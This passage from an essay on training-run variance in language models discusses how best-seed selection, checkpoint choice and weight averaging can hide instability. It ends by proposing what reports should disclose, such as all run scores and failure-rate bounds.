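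Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds for three models and five sequences of training stages. The typical standard deviation across seeds was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. By comparison, changing the training data moved one model's agreement score from 0.00 to 0.99. Their main finding, that models exaggerate the imbalance in their training data, held with every seed.

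The spread also seemed to depend on the training stage. Adding DPO after SFT gave a smaller spread than SFT alone in all three models, for example 0.012 against 0.023 for OLMo 2. Replacing DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question, gave a spread of 0.064 in two of the three models. With three seeds these differences are tentative, but they suggest that a spread measured at one stage may not apply to the next.

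The value study found only a small spread across seeds, but it deserves as much weight as the more dramatic results. Its training data directly taught the trait that Liu and colleagues measured, which may explain the small spread. In the studies of harmfulness and cognitive biases, the trait was a side effect of training for something else, so the seed may have influenced it more. Very one-sided training data may also partly explain the value study's small spread, because such data push the agreement score close to 0 or 1, where it has little room to vary.

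None of these three studies repeated a best-of-n procedure. They show that traits that the usual selection scores don't measure can vary between seeds, sometimes a lot and sometimes very little. Accuracy doesn't even determine a model's individual answers. In the Laya experiments, two seeds of one recipe disagreed on 9.5% of decisions.

### Does it matter what the other runs did?

Some developers would say that only the released model matters, because its weights are fixed, anyone can test them directly, and users never receive the discarded models. On this view, training five models and releasing the best is ordinary quality control, and the spread among the other four is no more relevant than the bugs in an early draft of a program.

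This argument is sound for someone who uses the released weights and tests them for the intended purpose. Selection may have inflated the published score, but testing on new questions solves that problem without any information about the other runs. Users can't assume that a high score makes the model typical or safe on untested traits, but the same is true of a model from a single run.

The argument fails when someone uses the recipe to train a new model, which Choi and colleagues point out is routine. Fine-tuning services apply one recipe to each customer's data, companies retrain when new data arrive, and researchers reuse published recipes. They usually do only one run each time. With the RoBERTa recipe, the best of the publisher's five runs would almost never be a failure, but about one in five customers would receive a failed model. A failed detector may flag no answers, which looks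 the same as a working detector finding no errors.

Published documentation rarely reveals this risk. Choi and colleagues examined 300 popular fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, four of which had no description. Only three descriptions gave results from more than one training run, and none gave a failure rate. Two stated that the released model was the best of three seeds but left out the other two results. In a random sample of 200 models, 56% of the descriptions listed a fixed seed (usually 42), which is little help to someone with different data or hardware.

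Even a complete record of the publisher's runs may not apply to another dataset. In the same study, BERT-base passed the 0.70 accuracy threshold in all 59 runs on question answering. With the same training settings, it missed the threshold in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue and 5 of 29 on summaries. Customers therefore need repeated runs on their own data. The publisher's scores are still a useful warning, since a recipe that often fails on its original task is a poor candidate for reuse.

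Reporting only the best seed also distorts comparisons between methods, because it favors methods whose scores vary more. Suppose two methods both average 70 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 points across seeds. The best of five runs would score 70.6 on average for the first method and 72.3 for the second. A reader who saw only the best scores would prefer the less reliable method, even though the expected score of a single new run is 70 for both.

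A self-training experiment in *Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how selecting the best seed can create an apparent improvement. Training a model on its own most common answers changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds, an average of almost zero. Reporting only the best seed would have shown a 4-point gain. Another method, STaR, gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points, so its improvement does not depend on choosing a favourable run.

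Choosing a checkpoint within a run can hide a different kind of instability, in which performance declines late in training. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, compared reinforcement learning methods for agents that complete tasks by typing commands. For every method, they evaluated the checkpoint with the highest success rate on a few dozen validation tasks. They note that a baseline that declines late in training can therefore be judged at an earlier, better checkpoint.

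This comparison is fair for developers who will check their own runs and stop in time. It is less informative for those who plan to train for a fixed number of steps, because the results table doesn't show the deterioration. Li and colleagues show it separately in their training curves. In the runs they plot, the standard method, GRPO, improved at first and then lost much of its gain, while their own method kept a higher reward.

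Li and colleagues report 25.2 ± 1.0 for the new method and 11.1 ± 0.3 for GRPO on one benchmark. The ± values come from evaluating the same checkpoint three times, and they state that measuring variation between trained models would require separate training runs. The 14-point gap is larger than most seed effects in the language-model studies above, so it may well be real, but a reader could easily mistake the small error bars for evidence that a new training run would score nearly the same.

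Both sides of the dispute are right about different claims. Once the developer confirms a best-seed score on new questions, it can support the claim that a particular model is good, but not that a recipe is good or that one method beats another, which is what most research papers claim.

### Averages can hide the spread too

The same test applies to averaging. A soup may reduce the variation between outcomes, but readers can't tell if a team publishes only the soup's score. The best 70-billion-parameter soup in the Tülu 3 experiments scored 72.5, while its two members scored 70.0 and 72.6. Readers who saw only the soup's score would not know that someone who trains the recipe once might get either member's result.

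The members' scores also help readers predict how much the soup would vary. If the members' standard deviation is 2 points and scores change linearly with the weights, a soup of four should have a standard deviation of about 1 point. Confirming this prediction would require several soups with no shared members. The Olmo 3 report at least lists the scores of the two runs behind its mid-training soup, so readers can see how much those runs differed.

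Building a greedy soup, or choosing the best of several soups, also involves selection, so a report should include the scores of the rejected combinations as well as those of the member models. Similarly, a smooth curve of checkpoint averages can hide large swings between individual checkpoints.

Someone who reuses the recipe benefits from the averaging only if they repeat it. A customer who can afford only one run gets the variance of a single run, however stable the publisher's averaged models are.

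### What a report should disclose

To tell whether a procedure removed instability or concealed it, readers need to know how many runs the team trained, including failed and discarded ones. Reporting the best of thirty runs involves much more selection than reporting the best of three. Runs from an earlier search over learning rates or datasets count too, because they gave the team more chances to find a lucky result.

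Readers also need every run's score, because failed runs are hard to see from the mean and standard deviation alone. The RoBERTa runs averaged 0.884, but almost none scored near that value. Most were close to 0.97, and the rest had failed. Of the 36 recipes Choi and colleagues tested, 27 had a mean above the 0.70 threshold, but 15 of those 27 fell below it in more than 10% of runs.

The scores should also cover traits that played no part in the selection, so that readers can estimate r and judge how much control the selection provided. The estimate will be rough. With ten runs and an observed correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval extends from about −0.4 to 0.8. Even if r were 0.8, choosing the best of five would leave about 65% of the trait's variance under the normal model, so the data would rule out a large reduction.

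The same scores can support different choices, so a report should state which tests the team used for selection, how it weighted them and whether it fixed the selection rule before seeing the results. If people also judged the candidates informally, as the Olmo 3 team did, the report should explain that step as far as possible. It should also include results on items that the team did not use for selection. Without them, readers can't tell whether the selected model is better or scored well by chance.

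*LODESTAR* shows that such a report can be short. It lists the scores of all three training runs (0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390) and uses the final checkpoint of each, so no choice between checkpoints affects the results. Its detailed statistical tests use the run with the middle score, so readers can see that its case was not built on the best run.

Researchers should also state which source of variation their error bars measure, because the variation from changing the test questions, resampling the answers or repeating the training run can differ greatly in size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos argue that papers with one run per configuration usually account only for the smaller source of error, the choice of test questions.

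For recipes that others will reuse, Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that states the required score, the number of runs, the number that failed and an upper bound on the failure rate. If none of N runs fails, the developer can conclude with 90% confidence that fewer than one run in ten would fail once

`0.9^N ≤ 0.1`

This requires 22 runs. Five successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 37% at the same confidence level.

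A developer could use the same method to test a selection procedure, as long as the final evaluation uses different questions from the selection. In each trial, the developer would train five models and keep the best, so 22 trials would require 110 training runs. That is practical for a small classifier but not for a 70-billion-parameter model. For large models, publishing the scores of the few existing runs takes little effort, and combining several teams' results could show how much a recipe's scores typically vary.
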